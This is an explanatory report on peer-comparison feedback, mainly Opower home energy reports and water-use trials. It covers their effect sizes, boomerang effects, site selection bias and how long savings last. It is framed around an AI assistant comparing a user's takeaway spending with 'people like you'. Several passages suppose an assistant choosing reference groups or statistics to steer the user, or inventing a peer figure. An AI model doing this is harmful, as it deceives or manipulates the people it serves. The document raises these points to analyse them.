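# AI Assistants, Social Comparison and the Line Between Influence and Manipulation

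## What is peer-comparison feedback, and how could an AI assistant use it?

Peer-comparison feedback is a message that shows a person their own figure on some measure beside a group's figure. A school can tell parents how many days their child and a typical classmate missed. An employer can show workers what their colleagues put into the pension plan. The best-known example is the home energy report, a regular letter or email in which a utility compares a household's energy use with that of similar homes nearby. Opower, the American company that developed the reports, launched in 2008, and ten years later the reports reached more than 60 million households, according to *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms: Reprise* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2018). *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) found that the reports cut electricity use by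 a modest 2.0% on average across trials with 600,000 households.

An AI assistant can make the same kind of comparison during a conversation, about anything it has data on. For example, an assistant with access to a user's bank records might answer a budgeting question with "you spend 40% more on takeaway food than people like you". This may be true, and it may well change how often the user orders takeaway. Judging such a message requires some vocabulary and some understanding of how researchers measure a message's effects on people.

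### Comparison, reference groups and norms

Social comparison means judging oneself against other people on some measure. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the first systematic theory of it in 1954. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison*, he held that people want to judge themselves accurately but usually lack an objective standard, so they compare themselves with other people, preferably similar ones. A runner who finishes ten kilometres in fifty minutes, for example, learns little from her time until she knows how others her age did.

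Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison as a behaviour change...*, break social comparison into steps: a person picks a standard, weighs up how they differ from it, and reacts. The comparison is upward if the standard seems superior, downward if it seems inferior, and lateral if the two seem about level. An upward comparison can motivate people when the standard looks attainable and discourage them when it does not, according to *Social comparison threat and coping*, a recent psychology paper. Calling a standard "superior" assumes a view about which end of the scale is good. The high end is good for savings, and the low end is good for electricity use and presumably for takeaway food, though a user who hates cooking and can afford the bill might disagree about the takeaways.

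Whoever writes the message chooses the reference group, the people the user is compared with. If the user spends $420 a month on takeaway food and "people like you" spend $300 on average, the user spends more by the 40% given earlier. If the group is narrowed to single people under 35 in the same city, the average might be $450, and the same user spends 7% less. The writer could also keep the first group but replace the average with the median, the amount spent by the person in the middle. A few heavy spenders pull an average up, so the median might be only $240, and it would be equally true that the user spends 75% more.

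A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) also calls these norms of "is" and norms of "ought", and it describes a test of both at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were taking the fossil wood. One sign was meant to discourage the theft but also told visitors that it was common, reading "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park". Another asked visitors please not to remove the wood. The researchers laid marked pieces along the paths, and 7.9% disappeared under the first sign, compared with 1.7% under the second.

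The takeaway sentence is worded as pure description, but few people would hear it that way from an assistant they had just asked for help with saving.

### Inside a home energy report

The report grew out of a small experiment in San Marcos, California. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) read the electricity meters of 290 households and hung notes on their doors. Each note gave the household's daily use, the neighbourhood average and some tips. On half the notes, chosen at random, the researchers also drew a happy face if the home was below the average or a sad face if it was above. They expected households that saw only the average to move towards it, so high users would use less but low users would use more. This increase among low users is called the boomerang effect. The researchers hoped to prevent it with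 the happy face, which added an injunctive norm (what people approve of) to the descriptive norm (what people do).

Opower turned the door note into a printed product. *Evidence from Two Large Field Experiments that Peer Comparison Feedback Can Reduce...* (Ayres, Raseman and Shih, 2009) lists four personalised parts in Opower's early reports: a chart comparing the household's recent use with its neighbours', the same comparison over twelve months, the household's use a year earlier, and advice.

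The neighbour chart uses horizontal bars to show the household's use, the average for its neighbours and the figure for "efficient neighbours". The neighbours are about 100 homes with similar characteristics, not necessarily on the same street. *Neighbor Comparison*, a current manual from Oracle, which now owns Opower, lists distance, floor area, heating type, building type and number of occupants as characteristics the match may use. A reader who doubts that the comparison is fair can click on "Who are my neighbors?" to see these characteristics. The match is limited by the available data. For example, Oracle does not match owners of electric cars with each other because it rarely knows who has one.

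**The "efficient neighbours" line** is the energy use of the twentieth home when the 100 homes are ranked from lowest use to highest. In Oracle's web version, the headline normally compares the household with this line, and switches to the average only for households that use more than average. If a home uses 450 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a month when its neighbours average 500 and the efficient line is at 350, it uses 10% less than average, but its headline shows it using 29% more than efficient neighbours. Oracle's stated purpose is to encourage more efficient behaviour. The current report itself, which Oracle's *Three-Bar Neighbor Comparison* describes, adds a second line of text comparing the home with similar homes in general.

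*Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2009) studied the Minnesota version, which labelled low users "Great" and moderate users "Good" and added smiling faces to the praise. The sad face used in San Marcos was dropped. According to *The Facts on Energy Reports*, a guide for Illinois customers from the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, customers who compare unfavourably get no smile.

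Opower picks energy-saving tips from a large library to suit each household. A home that uses a lot of energy in summer is more likely to get one about efficient air conditioners.

Utilities can also choose between wordings such as "neighbors" and "similar homes" based on how they expect customers to react, according to Oracle's *Normative Comparison FAQs*. Lindquist (2020) writes in *Revamped home energy report shows what really motivates us to cut energy use*, an article for Oracle, that some customers found the neighbour comparison embarrassing or offensive. The redesign she describes replaces the comparison with the most efficient neighbours with an "efficiency zone" for the household to reach. But a sample report from Oracle defines that zone as the 20% of homes in the comparison group that used the least energy, so the redesign keeps the reference group and gives it a friendlier name.

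### How a field experiment isolates the effect of a message

A randomised field experiment can measure how much the reports change energy use. In Minnesota, the experiment randomly assigned 39,217 of 78,492 eligible households to get reports and the rest to a control group that got none. Both groups had the same weather, prices and news, so any difference in their average use, beyond what chance would produce, is the average effect of the reports. A utility would learn very little by comparing bills before and after its first mailing, since a mild winter also lowers bills. Comparing customers who asked for the reports with those who did not is no better, because the ones who ask already care about energy.

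At the three sites studied in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014), households used about 30 kWh of electricity a day before the reports began. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely homes spread around that average, was roughly 15 kWh. Suppose that after a year the control group averages 30.0 kWh and the group with reports 29.4. The average effect is a cut of 0.6 kWh a day, or 2%. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation gives the standardised effect, 0.6 / 15 = 0.04. Researchers write this as *d* or, with a small correction, *g*, and use it to compare effects measured in different units, such as kilowatt-hours, exam marks and glasses of beer. By a common rule of thumb 0.2 counts as small, so 0.04 is tiny. The reports can still be worthwhile, because a letter costs little and the standardised effect is small partly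 because electricity use varies so much between homes.

Detecting a small effect takes a large experiment. With 1,000 homes in each group, chance alone would typically move the difference between the averages by about 0.7 kWh, which is more than the whole effect. With groups as large as Minnesota's, it would move the difference by about 0.1 kWh.

People who drop out can also distort the result. Suppose the letters have no effect, but 20 of the 1,000 homes that receive them find them annoying and cancel, and those 20 use 60 kWh a day. Leaving them out lowers the group's average from 30 kWh to 29.4, so the letters appear to save 2%. For this reason, Ayres and colleagues kept the households that cancelled (2% at one utility, 1% at the other) in the group to which the lottery had assigned them. This method, called intention-to-treat analysis, compares everyone assigned to get the message with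 everyone assigned not to, whatever they did with it afterwards.

Even a flawless trial measures only the effect of what differed between the groups. In Minnesota, that was the entire letter, with its chart, history and tips. Allcott says plainly that the experiment provides no evidence that the comparison in particular caused the effect, although newspapers had concluded that it did. In San Marcos, every household got the neighbourhood average and a lottery decided which ones also got a face, so the trial could test the face but had no group without a message. Hoppen and colleagues therefore sort trials by what the control group received. Some control groups got nothing, while others got something less than a comparison, most often feedback on their own behaviour alone. An experiment on the takeaway sentence could isolate the effect of the comparison by showing some users "you spent $420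 on takeaway food last month" and others the same figure with the comparison attached.

### The assistant's version

ChatGPT can already read bank records like those in the example. In May 2026 OpenAI began to let some subscribers in the United States connect their financial accounts, which gives ChatGPT access to their balances and transactions. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a sample answer for a user who wants to save a little more. The answer totals the user's spending on dining and drinks since February at about $1,620 and proposes a cap of $450 a month. It gives no figure for other people, but it does call the grocery bill "Normal", which is a comparison that doesn't name the reference group.

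To tell a user "40% more than people like you", an assistant needs a peer figure. The figure might come from other customers' records or a household survey, or a language model might make it up, and the user would see the same sentence in each case. Comparison framing means presenting advice or information in terms of how the user stands relative to others, and an assistant can vary it more than a utility can. Opower had to choose a layout and a matching rule, then print millions of letters using them. An assistant can choose the measure, the group and the wording for each user, at the moment when that user is deciding something. It can also answer when the user asks who these people are, which a letter can't do.

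This report uses three terms for kinds of influence. A *nudge*, a term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008, is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts behaviour without changing the options or their prices. Allcott counts the energy letters as nudges. *Persuasion* is influence through reasons or evidence that a person can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* is influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person's judgement. This definition is a placeholder, because philosophers disagree about which ways of influencing judgement are wrongful.

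The terms "nudge", "persuasion" and "manipulation" overlap. The sentence about takeaway is a nudge by this definition, since it doesn't remove any restaurants from the user's options or raise any prices. It might also be persuasion, if the 40% figure is real and the user can find out where it comes from. Whether it is manipulation depends on which account of manipulation is right, and on facts about the assistant that aren't in the sentence, such as why it chose that comparison group.

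Experiments can measure how much a comparison like this changes what people do, and for how long. They can't settle when it is wrong to influence someone this way, though some of the relevant facts can be tested. The size of the effect doesn't settle that question either. An assistant that invents the 40% figure, for example, has deceived its user even if the user's order doesn't change.

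## How much does comparison with neighbours change energy and water use?

In large American trials, home energy reports have cut electricity use by roughly 1% to 2% on average. The small experiment behind them suggested a larger effect. In San Marcos, Schultz and colleagues left two notes at each home, a week apart. Some homes that had been using more than the neighbourhood average got notes that gave the average without a smiling or frowning face. Their daily use fell from 21.5 kWh to 20.3 within a week, a cut of almost 6%.

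Among homes that had been using less than the average, those that got no face increased their use from 10.4 kWh a day to 11.3, or nearly 9%. This was the boomerang effect the researchers had predicted. Low users whose notes carried a happy face increased their use by only 0.24 kWh, which could be chance. At the last meter reading, three weeks after the second note, low users were up 0.98 kWh without the face and 0.10 kWh with it. Heavy users who got a sad face cut 1.72 kWh in the first week, compared with 1.22 for those who didn't, so the sad face may also have helped a little, but that difference could easily be chance.

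### Was the boomerang real?

These figures compare each group of homes with its own past, and every home in the experiment got a note, so regression to the mean could produce the San Marcos pattern even if social norms had no effect. A family that was away for part of the baseline fortnight would count as a low user, and its electricity use would rise when it came home, with or without a note. Use would likewise fall after guests left a home that had counted as a heavy user because of their visit.

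*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) followed up the San Marcos study with two experiments on students, one measuring how much fruit they ate and the other how many unhealthy snacks. This time, some students got no message. Telling students how they compared with others did not change what they ate in either experiment, relative to those who got no message.

Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between notes with and without a face, since the notes were assigned at random and both groups should have drifted equally. In the first week, energy use rose by 0.65 kWh more among low users without a face than among those with one. A rough calculation from the published figures puts that gap at about 1.4 times its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. Researchers usually want about 2. Over the next three weeks the gap was 0.88 kWh, or about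 2.0 standard errors. The evidence that the happy face stopped a boomerang is therefore borderline, and an experiment with 290 homes split into four groups was unlikely to give much stronger evidence.

### Sacramento and Puget Sound

Ayres and colleagues studied far more homes, and their control groups received no reports. In April 2008 the Sacramento Municipal Utility District began sending Opower's reports to 35,000 households, with another 50,000 as controls. Over the following year the reports cut electricity use by 2.1%. The saving was about 1% in May, just after the first reports arrived, and more than 2.5% by August. It shrank in the autumn and passed 2.5% again in March.

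A weakness of the Sacramento lottery was that Opower assigned whole blocks of 50 to 100 homes together, hoping that neighbours would discuss their reports. The two groups did not quite match at the start, as homes in the report group had used 0.3 kWh a day more in 2006. That difference is more than half the saving the researchers later measured, but adjusting for past use, house size, weather and many other factors changed the estimated saving only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

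The second trial, at Puget Sound Energy in Washington State, assigned about 84,000 homes individually. In the seven months after October 2008, the reports cut both electricity and gas use by 1.2%. Ayres and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller than in Sacramento partly because the trial had not run for as long.

**Monthly or quarterly letters.** In Sacramento, households with monthly letters saved 2.35% and those with quarterly letters about 1.5%. But Opower had sent the monthly letters to the heavier users, who had more to cut. Only Puget Sound assigned the frequency at random, and there the electricity savings were 1.25% for monthly letters and 1.05% for quarterly ones, too close to tell apart. Each quarterly letter saved the customer $5.57, compared with $2.06 for each monthly one. J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports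 a larger difference of 0.5 percentage points in favour of monthly letters, based on two utilities that randomised the frequency. Monthly letters probably save more energy than quarterly ones, but far less than three times as much.

Sacramento also tried two layouts and two sizes of envelope. The layout with more charts and less text, sent in an ordinary business envelope, saved nearly 3%, while the other three combinations each saved less than 2%. The researchers guess that more people opened the business envelope because it looked like the one the bill came in.

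**Heavy and light users.** Ayres and colleagues sorted the homes into ten equal groups by how much energy they had used for their size. In Sacramento, the heaviest tenth cut their use by nearly 7%, while the two lightest tenths increased theirs. At Puget Sound, the heaviest tenth cut their use by 6.0%, the lightest tenth increased theirs by 3.4%, and the next two tenths also used more. These figures compare each tenth with control homes in the same tenth, so regression to the mean does not explain them. This looks like the boomerang effect that could not be established in San Marcos, and it appeared despite the smiling faces Opower had put in the reports to prevent it. Ayres and colleagues were not worried, because a utility can stop sending reports to its lightest users.

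In daily meter readings at Puget Sound, Sundays and Mondays accounted for 38% of the saving, compared with 29% if it had been spread evenly across the week. This suggests people paid more attention to their energy use at the weekend, perhaps turning down the heating on Sunday and leaving it down overnight. The pattern could also come from new washing machines in households that do their laundry on Sundays.

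The share of households that cancelled their reports, 1% to 2%, is a poor measure of how many people disliked the comparison, because it includes only those who disliked it enough to contact the utility.

Opower supplied all the data for both trials, including the utilities' data, and two people from the company commented on drafts of the paper. Sacramento's utility had hired a separate firm to evaluate the programme, but the published estimates are based on the data Opower supplied.

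### Why the first results were too high

Two years later Allcott calculated that electricity prices would have to rise by 11% to 20% to match, in the short run, the 2.0% average cut from the letters in his pooled trials. The equivalent price rise is this large because people respond little to prices in the short run. His figures imply that a 10% rise cuts use by only 1.0% to 1.8%. Over several years, people respond more to prices as they replace heaters and fridges, so the equivalent price rise would be smaller.

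In Allcott's pooled trials, the tenth of households that used the most energy cut their use by 6.3%, close to the figures from Sacramento and Puget Sound. The tenth that used the least cut theirs by 0.3%, so there was no boomerang effect, in which low users increase their use. Ayres and colleagues ranked homes by energy use relative to floor area, which may explain some of the difference between their results and Allcott's.

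Allcott also tested whether the degree of praise mattered. Opower's reports gave different labels to homes on either side of a cut-off, so two homes with almost the same energy use could get different degrees of approval. He compared homes just above and just below the cut-off and found that the label made no significant difference to whether low users increased their consumption. Because this test compared more praise with less, it doesn't show whether some praise is better than none, which was the question in San Marcos, but it adds no evidence that the smiling face works.

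By 2013, Opower had run enough trials to check the 2% figure. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, compiled results from 111 of them at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in twelve in the United States. Energy use fell by an average of 1.31% in the first year, with reductions in individual trials ranging from 0.50% to 2.63%. The average reduction was 1.7% in the first ten trials and 1.26% in the next 101.

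Allcott then tested whether data from the first ten trials could have predicted the results of the later ones. He used detailed records for 508,000 households and allowed for differences such as how many homes had electric heating. The predicted savings were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Later sites with high predicted savings were also no more likely than others to have high actual savings.

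The first ten trials were sound experiments, but their sites were unrepresentative. Allcott calls this site selection bias, which occurs when a programme is first adopted or tested in places where it works unusually well. He found several reasons for it in this case.

- Utilities often began with their heaviest users, who respond most, and added lighter users later.
- Places with richer and more environmentally minded residents were likelier to sign up, and people there responded more to the letters.
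- Utilities owned by investors tended to join later, after others had shown that the reports worked and states had tightened their conservation rules. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they paid less attention to what the company sent them.

San Marcos fits the pattern. Allcott describes it as a wealthy suburb and says the door notes there had three to six times the effect of even the first ten Opower programmes.

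Opower's contracts prevented it from sharing household records from many of the later trials, so its own analysts calculated the savings, using methods and code they had agreed with Allcott. The evidence therefore still depends on the vendor, though it is somewhat reassuring that its figures were worse for its business than those already in the newspapers.

### What a 2% cut is worth

The average American home uses 10,766 kWh of electricity a year, according to a government figure that Schultz and colleagues cite in their 2018 look back at the San Marcos study. A 2% cut is 215 kWh a year, or 0.6 kWh a day, about what an old 60-watt light bulb uses in ten hours. At 15 cents per kWh, roughly what Sacramento's customers were paying, that saves $32 a year. At the later average of 1.31%, the saving is 141 kWh and $21 a year, or less than two dollars a month, which few households would notice on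 the bill.

Ayres and colleagues estimated that if Sacramento's utility sent reports to all of its nearly 593,000 households, they would use 111 million kWh less per year and save $15.3 million on their bills. That is as much electricity as about 12,000 of those homes use. They assumed that the trial's results would hold for every household. If the reports reduced use by 1.31%, the total would be about 70 million kWh, or what nearly 8,000 homes use. These savings don't account for the cost of printing and posting the reports.

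Heavy users save several times as much energy as light users, so a utility can save more per report by choosing which households receive one. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Behavior and Energy Savings*, an analysis of Opower programmes in 11 utility areas, suggests that the average saving could more than triple if utilities sent reports only to the households whose past energy use showed the most promise. The total saving would not triple, because the average would rise mainly from leaving out households that barely respond.

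### Water, and other countries

The Opower trials tested whole letters, but a water trial tested the comparison separately. Ferraro and Price (2011), in *Using Non-Pecuniary Strategies to Influence Behavior*, used data from more than 100,000 households. They worked with the Cobb County Water System in Georgia, which served about 170,000 customers (Price, *Behavioral Economics and Residential Water Demand*). Some households got technical advice on saving water, others got an appeal to save it for the common good, and others were also told how their use compared with their neighbours'. The comparison reduced water use more than the appeal or the advice. The effect was largest among heavy users, as with electricity, and faded over time.

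This is better evidence for comparison itself than the 2% from the energy letters, because the alternative was another message about saving water.

It is less certain that the energy reports work as well outside the United States. In *Social norms and energy conservation beyond the US*, Andor, Gerster and colleagues (2020) describe a large randomised trial in Germany that found considerably smaller effects than the American trials. German homes also use much less electricity, so even the same percentage reduction would save fewer kilowatt-hours. If a household uses half as much electricity and responds half as strongly, a letter to it saves a quarter as much but costs about the same to send. Andor and colleagues estimate that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide this way costs around $500 in Germany, while in the United States it can cost as little as $25. They conclude that the reports are not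 a cost-effective climate policy in Germany and would be promising in only a few countries, unless utilities concentrate on the households that respond most.

The effect may depend on the medium as well as the country. Dolan and Metcalfe (2013) found that information about social norms cut energy use by about 6%, but not when people received it online. This is only one result, and utilities now send many reports by email, but it gives some reason to doubt that a comparison on a screen has the same effect as one in a letter.

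### Two recent trials

Oracle, Opower's owner, has since tested a report that compares customers' electricity use with their neighbours' only during the evening peak, from 5 to 8 pm, when electricity is most expensive. The trial ran from May 2025 to January 2026 at a municipal utility in California and included 313,417 customers. *Timing is Everything*, by Fredman and Tight, who both work for Oracle, reports the results.

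Of these customers, 59,929 had never received a home energy report. They were randomly assigned to get the new report, an existing report or no report. The existing report compares total use and adds advice about peak prices. Compared with no report, the new report cut peak use by 0.65% on average and the existing one by 0.66%, so aiming the comparison at peak hours made no difference for newcomers. The other 253,488 customers were already getting reports. Half of them switched to the new version, and their peak use fell by a further 0.15%.

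Neither report had a statistically significant effect on total monthly use. The estimated cut for newcomers was 0.26%, far below the 1.31% average in the older trials. Fredman and Tight say savings usually grow during the first year, and they cite a 2022 review of Opower evaluations since 2018 that found an average of 1.16%. Their summary features larger numbers, including a peak-hour reduction of 1.51%. That figure was the best of 27 results, one for each of the three peak hours in each of the nine months, so the averages are a better guide.

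Some customers' reports could also include a dollar figure for what they would save by matching their efficient neighbours at peak times. Adding the figure made no significant difference, but Oracle showed it only if the gap was worth more than $75 a year, and fewer than a third of those reports included it.

Goette and Lim (2026), in *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, tested a social comparison against feedback on a person's own behaviour. They worked in four student residences at the National University of Singapore, with about 2,200 residents and 257 shared bathrooms. In some bathrooms, a poster ranked the bathroom's average shower against those of similar bathrooms, on a colour scale from green to red. In others, the shower head lit up green, turned yellow, orange and red as the water ran, and blinked red after 24 litres. Some bathrooms had both, and the control bathrooms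 had only a general poster about saving resources.

The average shower had used 34.6 litres. The coloured lights, which showed students how much water they were using as they showered, cut that by 15.9%, and the ranking poster cut it by 3.5%. The 3.5% is an average over bathrooms with and without the lights. The poster saved 2.0 litres per shower, or nearly 6%, in bathrooms without the lights, but only about 0.3 litres in bathrooms with them.

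A similar poster about air conditioning had no detectable effect. Goette and Lim could rule out a change of 12 minutes a day, or 5.6% of average use, so they could have missed a saving of the size Opower usually gets. Students paid for air conditioning by the minute, but their rent included water. The comparison had a detectable effect only where using less saved students no money, though one might expect it to work better where saving also cuts a bill. Perhaps students who paid for cooling had already cut as much as they were willing to. But showers and air conditioning differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this trial how much the payment mattered.

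The shower posters also produced a boomerang effect. Goette and Lim estimate that the poster cut each shower by 3.9 litres in a bathroom that used more water than 90% of the others, but added 1.2 litres in one that used less water than 90% of the others. The posters showed these low-use bathrooms in green. Unlike the San Marcos experiment, this one could allow for regression to the mean, because it also tracked heavy-use and light-use bathrooms without a posted ranking.

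## How long does the effect last?

Most of the savings described so far were measured within about a year, while the letters were still arriving. After that, people might tire of the letters and stop responding. If the utility stops sending them, the savings might vanish at once or last for years. Lasting savings could come from habits, such as turning off lights, or from purchases, such as better bulbs, which save electricity even if people forget the letters.

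Allcott and Rogers followed 234,000 homes in Opower's three longest-running trials, one in the upper Midwest and two on the West Coast, for four to five years. The homes that got letters had been chosen at random. After about two years, the letters stopped for roughly a third of these homes, also chosen at random, and continued for the rest. The researchers could measure how much of the saving remained by comparing the homes whose letters stopped with homes that had never had any, and what further letters added by comparing them with the homes whose letters continued. Opower supplied the data, but its agreement with the researchers let it review the paper only for factual accuracy.

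### Do people tire of the letters?

At one West Coast site, the meters recorded each home's use every day, so Allcott and Rogers could see how use changed after each letter. Within a week or two of the first letter's arrival in October 2008, households cut their use by 0.3 to 0.4 kWh a day, a little over 1%. Among homes with quarterly letters, about half of that initial saving had gone within two months. After the next letter, households cut their use again, and then it rose again, a pattern the researchers call "action and backsliding".

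Daily use fell by nearly 0.2 kWh between the week before each of the first four letters arrived and the week after. At the rate the quarterly group's savings were shrinking, a cut of that size would have disappeared in just over three months without another letter. From the fifth letter on, the immediate cut was less than a fifth as large.

People reacted less to each new letter, but at all three sites the total electricity saving was larger in the second year than in the first. Perhaps this was because they now turned off the lights without a reminder.

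The backsliding also suggests that the letters did more than inform people. People who learned that they used more energy than their neighbours would still have known it two weeks later, but by then the backsliding had begun. Allcott and Rogers think the early letters worked mainly as reminders that temporarily drew attention to energy use.

Some homes were chosen at random to stop getting letters, which gives the clearest evidence on whether people tire of them. In the third to fifth years, homes that still got letters saved 50% to 60% more than homes that no longer did. Their savings were still growing at the two sites that kept to the original schedule, but fell slightly at the third, which cut back to two letters a year.

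Later evaluations broadly agree. *Home Energy Reports and Beyond* (2026), a review by ACEEE, an American group that promotes energy efficiency, found that savings grow for about two years and then continue for as long as the reports do. But the averages vary widely. ACEEE's *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026) reports average electricity savings of 0.31% to 2.29% in evaluations published in 2023 and 2024.

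The evidence on AI-personalised messages covers much shorter periods. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), the electricity savings from messages personalised by a language model grew until the second round and then held steady. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people for 28 days, which is too short to detect fatigue that takes a year to set in. It found early gains that levelled off, and participants' comments showed some signs that they were getting used to the messages.

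### After the last letter

Once the letters stopped, the saving shrank by about 10% to 20% a year, four to eight times slower than it had between the early letters. Over the two to three years Allcott and Rogers observed, homes whose letters had ended still used about 0.6 kWh (2%) less a day than the control group.

Suppose a home is saving 2% of its electricity when its last letter arrives. Allcott and Rogers assume that the saving falls in a straight line, so a decay of 10% a year reduces it by 0.2 percentage points every year.

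| Years since the last letter | Saving if it decays by 10% a year | Saving if it decays by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0 |

Without another letter, the home saves about 820 kWh over the five years if the saving fades at the slower rate and 550 kWh if it fades at the faster one, compared with about 1,100 kWh if it never faded. At 15 cents per kWh, the 820 kWh is worth $123 and the 550 kWh is worth $82.

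The straight line is a simplification. If the home instead lost 10% of its remaining saving each year, it would still be saving 1.2% after five years. If it lost 20% each year, it would still be saving 0.7%. The zero in the last row is therefore a projection well beyond the period the researchers observed.

Two years of letters had saved each household $100 to $149 in electricity by the time the data ended, and nearly 60% of that saving came after the last letter. Regulators had typically assumed that savings stopped when the letters did, which would have put the figure at $41 to $63.

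Decay rates in other American trials vary much more widely. IEA DSM (2019), an international research programme on energy demand, cites rates of 2% to 30% a year, often reaching 20% in the first year. If the saving shrinks by the same amount each year, it disappears in under four years at the 30% rate and in 50 years at the 2% rate.

### Habits or light bulbs?

Allcott and Rogers checked the utilities' rebate and loan records for new equipment. At one site, 48 of every 1,000 homes that got letters had joined a programme for efficient appliances, insulation or heating and cooling, compared with 44 of every 1,000 in the control group. That difference accounted for less than 2% of the saving. The rest must have come from habits or smaller purchases that were not in the records.

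Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, used house moves to separate the effect of residents' habits from the effect of changes to the house. When a family moved out, Opower stopped sending letters to the address, but the utility kept reading the meter. The old residents' habits left with them, so if homes that used to get letters still use less electricity than control homes whose residents also moved, the likely explanation is a physical change to the building, such as insulation around the doors.

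The researchers pooled 38 Opower experiments from 2008 to 2013, covering 1.8 million homes. In 139,908 of these, the original residents moved out after Opower had produced at least four reports for the home. Opower also produced reports for control homes but did not post them. The posted reports cut electricity use by 2.1% before the move and 1.1% afterwards, so about 52% of the saving stayed with the house. The standard error is 13 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from about a quarter to three quarters. An earlier draft, *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (2017), estimated the share at 35% to 55%.

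Reading the 52% as the contribution of equipment requires three assumptions.

- **The letters did not affect who moved.** This looks safe. About 8% of homes entered the sample of movers whether or not they got letters, and the two groups had used similar amounts of electricity before the trial.
- **The letters did not affect who moved in.** If frugal people were drawn to the improved homes, the method would mistake their habits for equipment. If heavy users were drawn to them, it would make the opposite mistake. Buyers rarely see the previous owner's electricity bills, and few people choose a house for its light bulbs, but the researchers had no data on the newcomers' earlier energy use to check this.
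- **The equipment stayed and kept working.** If families took their efficient lamps with them, or control homes later caught up, equipment accounted for more than 52% of the original saving.

Differences between types of home support the equipment explanation. Electric heating increased the saving by 3.0 percentage points before the move and 2.4 afterwards. This makes sense because sealing a draughty door saves far more electricity in a home with electric heating. In rented homes, the letters worked about as well as elsewhere while the tenant stayed, but no detectable saving remained after they left. Tenants have little reason to improve a landlord's property, and often aren't allowed to.

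Brandon and colleagues reject the earlier conclusion that equipment hardly mattered, arguing that rebate records miss cheap purchases. They calculate that a household could match the whole average saving by replacing two to four old 60-watt bulbs used for five hours a day. Few people would fill in a rebate form for that. The researchers also estimate that counting the cost of items such as bulbs and door strips lowers the net benefit of the reports by 14% to 56%. The trials took place when many homes still had old bulbs to replace. Homes that already have efficient bulbs have less left to buy, so today less of the saving might last after the letters stop.

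The other 48% does not necessarily disappear when the letters stop. A family that had learned to turn off the lights may have kept doing so in its new home, where the researchers could not follow it.

### One letter in a drought

The Georgia water experiment tested whether a single message can have a lasting effect. Bernedo, Ferraro and Price (2014), in *The Persistent Impacts of Norm-Based Messaging and Their Implications for Water Conservation*, followed its households for seven summers. The letters went out once, in May 2007, during a drought. The comparison gave the household's use the previous summer, the county median, and the percentage of neighbours who had used less.

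Households that got the comparison used 4.8% less water than the control group in the first summer and 2.5% less in the second. From 2009 to 2011, the saving was between 1.3% and 1.7%. In 2012 and 2013, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Households saved slightly more water in the four summers from 2008 to 2011 combined than in the summer of the drought letter.

The paper's abstract describes the effect as detectable six years later, but this is true only of owner-occupied homes whose owners had not moved. These homes used 1.4% less water in 2013, a difference about 1.9 standard errors from zero, after showing no saving in 2012. The evidence for an effect lasting four years is much better than the evidence for six.

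Households that got the appeal without the comparison cut their use by 2.7% in the first summer, but by December the effect was undetectable. This suggests that the comparison helped the saving last, although a smaller effect is also harder to detect as it fades.

Here, by contrast, homes whose original residents had left showed no saving by 2010, while those whose residents had stayed were saving 726 gallons a summer. Bernedo and colleagues concluded that the letter had changed people's habits, or led them to buy things they could take with them, such as washing machines or portable sprinklers.

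Ferraro and Price worked on both studies of house moves, and the newer paper attributes the conflicting results to the small number of movers in Georgia. That is plausible, because only about 8,000 homes had changed hands. The estimate for those homes was only about 1.5 standard errors from half the saving among households that stayed, so it is weak evidence against lasting changes to the house. Water may also differ from electricity, since most of the water saving seems to have come from watering lawns less, and few homes in the county had built-in sprinkler systems to upgrade.

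The sender doesn't always want the effect to last. The water utility needed people to use less during a drought. If demand stays low afterwards, a utility may have to raise its prices, which could anger the customers who had cooperated.

### When a message leaves nothing behind

The slow decay of 10% to 20% a year came after about two years of letters, so it is a poor guide to what one message will do. Allcott and Rogers estimate that a single energy letter would save 23 kWh in total, less than an average home in their trials used in a day. Brandon and colleagues found almost no saving after residents moved out of homes that had received three letters or fewer, which suggests that those residents had not bought any lasting equipment.

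How long the effect lasts also depends on the subject of the message. Brandon and colleagues found that a year after people stopped receiving social comparisons, an average of 65% of the effect remained for energy and water, but only 4% for voting, charitable giving, saving money and complying with rules. They attribute the gap to equipment, since an efficient fridge goes on saving electricity but nothing similar keeps a person voting. This explanation fits their findings on house moves, but the trials also differed in how many messages people received, and some of the one-year figures come from fitted curves rather than measurements. The Georgia letter is also a counterexample to any rule that the effects of single messages fade quickly.

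Telling a user that they spend 40% more on takeaway food than similar people doesn't change the equipment in their home. If they cook for a fortnight and then forget about it, the closest comparison is probably the first energy letters, which lost half their effect within two months. If the remark leads the user to set up a monthly transfer into savings, the change could last much longer, because they would have to act to undo it. Brandon and colleagues suggest pairing comparisons with automatic arrangements like this.

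An assistant could repeat the comparison every month at almost no cost. At the two energy sites that kept their original schedule, the effect of repeated letters was still growing after more than four years.

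## Does comparison work on voters, taxpayers, doctors, savers and workers?

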